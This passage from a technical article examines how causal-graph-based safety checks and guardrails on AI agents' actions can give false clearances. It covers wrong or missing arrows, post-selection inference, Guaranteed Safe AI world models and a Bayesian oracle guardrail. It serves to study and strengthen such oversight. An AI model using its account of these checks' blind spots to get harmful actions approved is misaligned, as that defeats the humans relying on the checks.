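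However long the log is, δ is close to 95% when the correlation is weak enough, because a test at the 5% level then detects it only about 5% of the time, which is also its false-positive rate. The harm can still be large, because strong effects can cancel each other and leave only a weak correlation. The impossibility theorem of Robins and colleagues extends this limit to every method that gives definite answers.

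A minimum effect size lets engineers bound δ. Suppose they can argue that every dependence in the original server room is either zero or a correlation of at least 0.05. With 20,000 records and a cut-off of 0.025, each test is wrong at most 0.04% of the time. PC needs at most 23 tests for this room, so δ is below 1% and the bound on false clearances is about 6%. But both the 0.05 figure and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes have to come from knowledge of the equipment. If there may be hidden common causes, the check also needs a limit on their strength, as in a sensitivity analysis.

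### Requiring every candidate graph to agree

A check can also keep a set of candidate graphs and allow an action only if the confidence bound is acceptable under each of them. CIVeX includes this rule, though Rovai tested it with only one graph at a time.

If the true graph is in the set, the check can give a false clearance only if the bound computed from the true graph fails. This happens with probability at most α, however many other candidates there are, and extra candidates can only cause more refusals. The check therefore doesn't need to divide α by the number of graphs. Rovai correctly says this in the main text, but divides α anyway in the appendix proof.

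If the true graph is missing from the set, agreement among all the graphs in the set guarantees nothing. In the power cap example, raising the cap by one unit lowers the stability margin by 0.5, but unrecorded conditions hide the harm. Suppose the log records only the electricity price, the cap and the margin. With a long log, each of the 25 possible acyclic graphs on these three variables gives an estimated effect of 0, +0.17 or +0.5. A check that allows the margin to fall by up to 0.1 would therefore approve the action under all 25 graphs.

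### Confidence intervals on a discovered graph

Using the same log to choose the graph and estimate the effect makes the usual confidence interval too narrow. The interval accounts for noise in the estimate but is computed as if the graph were known. If the graph is wrong for the query, the interval is centred on the wrong number.

Choosing among adjustment sets can raise the failure rate even when every set is valid. In the server room, holding the sensor reading, the load or both fixed gives the right effect of cooling. Each of the three resulting confidence bounds fails at most 5% of the time, but if the selection tended to favor a bound that had failed, the failure rate could reach 15%. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) relates ignoring this problem to Freedman's paradox, in which variables selected from pure noise look significant when tested on the same data.

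Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, measured the combined error by simulating dense random systems with ten variables. They gave the PC algorithm part of the time order. Their uncorrected 95% intervals combined the estimates from every graph in the learned equivalence class, but still contained the true effect less than 65% of the time at every sample size they tried.

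**Sample splitting** uses one part of the log to choose the graph and the other to estimate the effect. This restores the α term, but Chang and colleagues note that the interval may still describe the wrong quantity if the graph is wrong. Splitting can increase δ because the discovery method gets fewer records. In the coolant system with coefficients of 0.2, splitting 10,000 records in half raises δ from 2.5% to 21% and makes the interval about 41% wider.

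An uneven split widens the interval less than an even one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Price of Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, consider using a number of records proportional to n^(3/4) for discovery, out of n in total. The interval is then wider than it would be if the graph were known, by a factor of 1 plus a term proportional to n^(−1/4). If discovery uses exactly n^(3/4) records, a log of 10,000 is split into 1,000 for discovery and 9,000 for the estimate, and the interval is only about 5% wider. But with 1,000 records, PC would get the coolant graph wrong 76% of the time.

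**Selective inference** uses the whole log both to learn the graph and to compute the estimate, then corrects the confidence interval for having chosen the graph from the same data. It compares the estimate only with estimates from logs that would lead to the same graph. Guo and colleagues derived this correction for FCI with Gaussian data. Given the sequence of tests and the signs of the correlations, the logs that lead to the same result form a region with flat sides in the space of test statistics. The estimate then approximately follows a Gaussian distribution restricted to certain intervals, which gives the corrected confidence interval.

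The coverage is exact if the noise variance is known and the regression includes the outcome's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes the outcome independent of all the others. Otherwise there is a distortion that more data does not remove. It depends on how much larger the outcome's unexplained variance is in this regression than in one on all the other variables:

ρ² = (unexplained variance in this regression) / (unexplained variance given all variables) − 1.

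In the original server room, the Markov blanket of temperature is load and cooling. A check that holds the load fixed meets the condition, so ρ² is zero. A check that instead holds the sensor reading fixed, because the sensor directly causes cooling, leaves three times as much variance unexplained, so ρ² is 2. This graph is an exception to Guo and colleagues' expectation that ρ² is small in sparse graphs.

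Selective inference corrects only the α term. Its interval covers the effect that the chosen adjustment set defines, which is the true effect only if the set is valid. The method in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* has the same limitation. It adds random noise to a score-based search so that the chosen graph depends less on the data, but it still targets the effect according to that graph.

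Selective intervals can also be unreliable near a test's threshold. *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods* (2025) finds that related methods can give extreme results when an effect is only marginally significant, and recommends them only when the test statistic is well above its critical value. The problem is milder when the selection restricts the estimate to a bounded range. The paper did not study FCI, but its finding is relevant because a check most needs a correction when dependences are weak.

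**Combining several graphs** also addresses δ. Chang and colleagues rerun PC 50 or 100 times with random noise added to each test statistic, discard graphs with contradictory arrows, and take the union of the intervals from the rest. With enough reruns, at least one probably finds the right graph. They proved that the union reaches its stated coverage as the log and the number of reruns grow, if faithfulness holds. They concede that the union can be wide, and its coverage fell in simulations when a tuning parameter made the graphs too sparse. The proof considers one fixed system at a time, so it doesn't give a sample size that is enough for every system.

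Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, shows that the union of the ordinary confidence intervals from every candidate graph contains the true effect at least 95% of the time in finite samples, even near violations of faithfulness. This guarantee requires a linear Gaussian system without hidden common causes, in which the outcome influences no other recorded variable, and the analyst must know a set of possible connections that includes all the true ones. Choosing one graph by its test results is less reliable. In one example with four variables, two common ways of choosing had worst-case coverage of at most 89% and 73% in large samples.

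That example also shows that the guarantee can require a wide interval. An action variable X affects a hazard Y, and a third variable Z either influences X or responds to it. A fourth variable, W, influences X and provides the only evidence about which is true. Suppose the effect of X on Y is 0.1 if Z influences X, and 1.1 if Z responds to X. If W has almost no influence on X, the data can't rule out either value. The union of the intervals from the two graphs then consists of two short intervals, one near 0.1 and one near 1.1. A single valid interval must also cover everything between them, so it stays wide however large the log grows.

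Under similar assumptions, Zhao classified every combination of a five-variable graph and one weak edge. In about 69% of the 26,988 combinations, a single interval that stays valid near the point where the edge disappears cannot shrink with more data. Reporting two short intervals instead does not help a safety check, because the check uses only the dangerous end. With a tolerance of 0.5, the check blocks the action either way.

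### Guarantees that assume few wrong arrows

Some designs try to bound the harm by assuming that only a small share of a learned graph's arrows is wrong. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes such a design for cyber defence, called C-MADF. The system uses PC or FCI to learn a causal graph from security logs, then turns the graph into a roadmap of the only steps an agent may take between stages such as gathering evidence and isolating a machine.

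Zhang and colleagues assume that a share ε of the learned arrows is wrong and that the errors affect only a limited fraction of decisions. Their main theorem uses a different quantity, ρ, which here means the largest probability at any step that the agent takes a transition the true graph does not allow. Over T steps, the expected number of such transitions is at most ρT.

The theorem adds up T probabilities, each assumed to be at most ρ. It doesn't derive ρ from ε, so measuring the accuracy of the arrows would not give a value for the bound. The bound also isn't necessarily small. With ρ at 5% and 20 steps per incident, it allows an average of one invalid transition per incident. Zhang and colleagues state that the result depends on the quality of the learned model and is not a global safety proof.

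Translating the graph into a roadmap can also change the kind of error, turning a missing arrow in the graph into an extra transition in the roadmap. The roadmap permits a step only after the causes of the next stage's variables have been dealt with. If the learned graph lacks one of those causes, the roadmap has one fewer requirement and may permit a step too early.

In general, a 5% error rate for arrows doesn't imply a 5% error rate for verdicts. Suppose the only route from an action to the hazard has three arrows, and each is missing from 5% of learned graphs. A path check allows the harmful action if any of the three is missing:

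| How the errors occur | False clearances |
|---|---|
| All three arrows are always missing together | 5% |
| Each arrow is missing independently | 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% |
| No two arrows are ever missing together | 15% |

With ten independent arrows in the route, the rate is 40%.

An average error rate of 5% over one graph implies even less. In a graph with 100 arrows, the five missing ones might be the only five that lead to the hazard variable. A path check would then allow every harmful action on the other variables. If the five missing arrows are unrelated to the hazard, the check makes no mistakes about it. Errors cluster in practice, as when one missed correlation reversed all four arrows in the extended coolant system. A useful assumption would therefore limit how often the graph loses every route from an action to the hazard. For a path check, that rate is δ.

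### Guarantees that rest on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to AI systems in general. It describes a family of designs, each of which has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

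The proof can reduce calculation errors almost to zero, but it does not reduce the chance that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues address that problem by ranking world models by how much assurance they provide. In ascending order, the ranking includes black-box simulators, machine-learned causal models, causal models that human experts have fully audited, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws. A sound abstraction never rules out anything the real system can do. Similarly, a causal graph with extra arrows but none missing never rules out a real path in a path check. However, if a model or graph rules out nothing, the check blocks every action.

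In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a guardrail to limit harm without relying on a single model of the world. It weights many hypotheses by their posterior probability and rejects an action if a sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts too much risk.

Part of the argument uses a general property of Bayesian updating. If the true hypothesis starts with probability p, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. A check that keeps every hypothesis above this level keeps the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, however long it runs. The guarantee requires no minimum effect size, and it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because the check may refuse an action forever.

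The guarantee requires the check to be cautious. If all 543 acyclic graphs on four variables start with equal probability and δ is 5%, the check must keep any graph with a posterior probability above about 0.009%. With ten variables the threshold falls to about 10⁻²⁰, so a graph with practically no support in the data could still block an action. If a graph's coefficients are unknown, the guarantee holds only on average over their prior. It might not hold for a well-regulated server room if the prior treats cancelling effects as rare.

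The true hypothesis must also have a positive prior probability. If an unrecorded common cause affects the room and every hypothesis excludes hidden causes, the guarantee does not apply. Ghosh and colleagues found that a posterior over graphs can assign high probability to wrong graphs in this situation. Bengio and colleagues present their results as theory and leave open how to turn them into practical guardrails.

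Both proposals have led to larger projects. Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build a "Scientist AI". This system would estimate the risk of other agents' actions without pursuing goals of its own.

Later research on learned world models gives more reasons to doubt the model itself. Wang and colleagues surveyed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. A model can retain everything it needs to predict rewards and still lose a variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. For example, a model trained to predict a server room's electricity bill might treat a working and a jammed fire damper as the same state, because the damper doesn't affect the bill. A proof based on that model would be valid for both states, although the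 same action might be safe in only one.

Wang and colleagues also note that a physics-based simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, which engineers can check before they rely on a proof. The validity of a learned simulator depends instead on its training data and on how well it generalises beyond that data.
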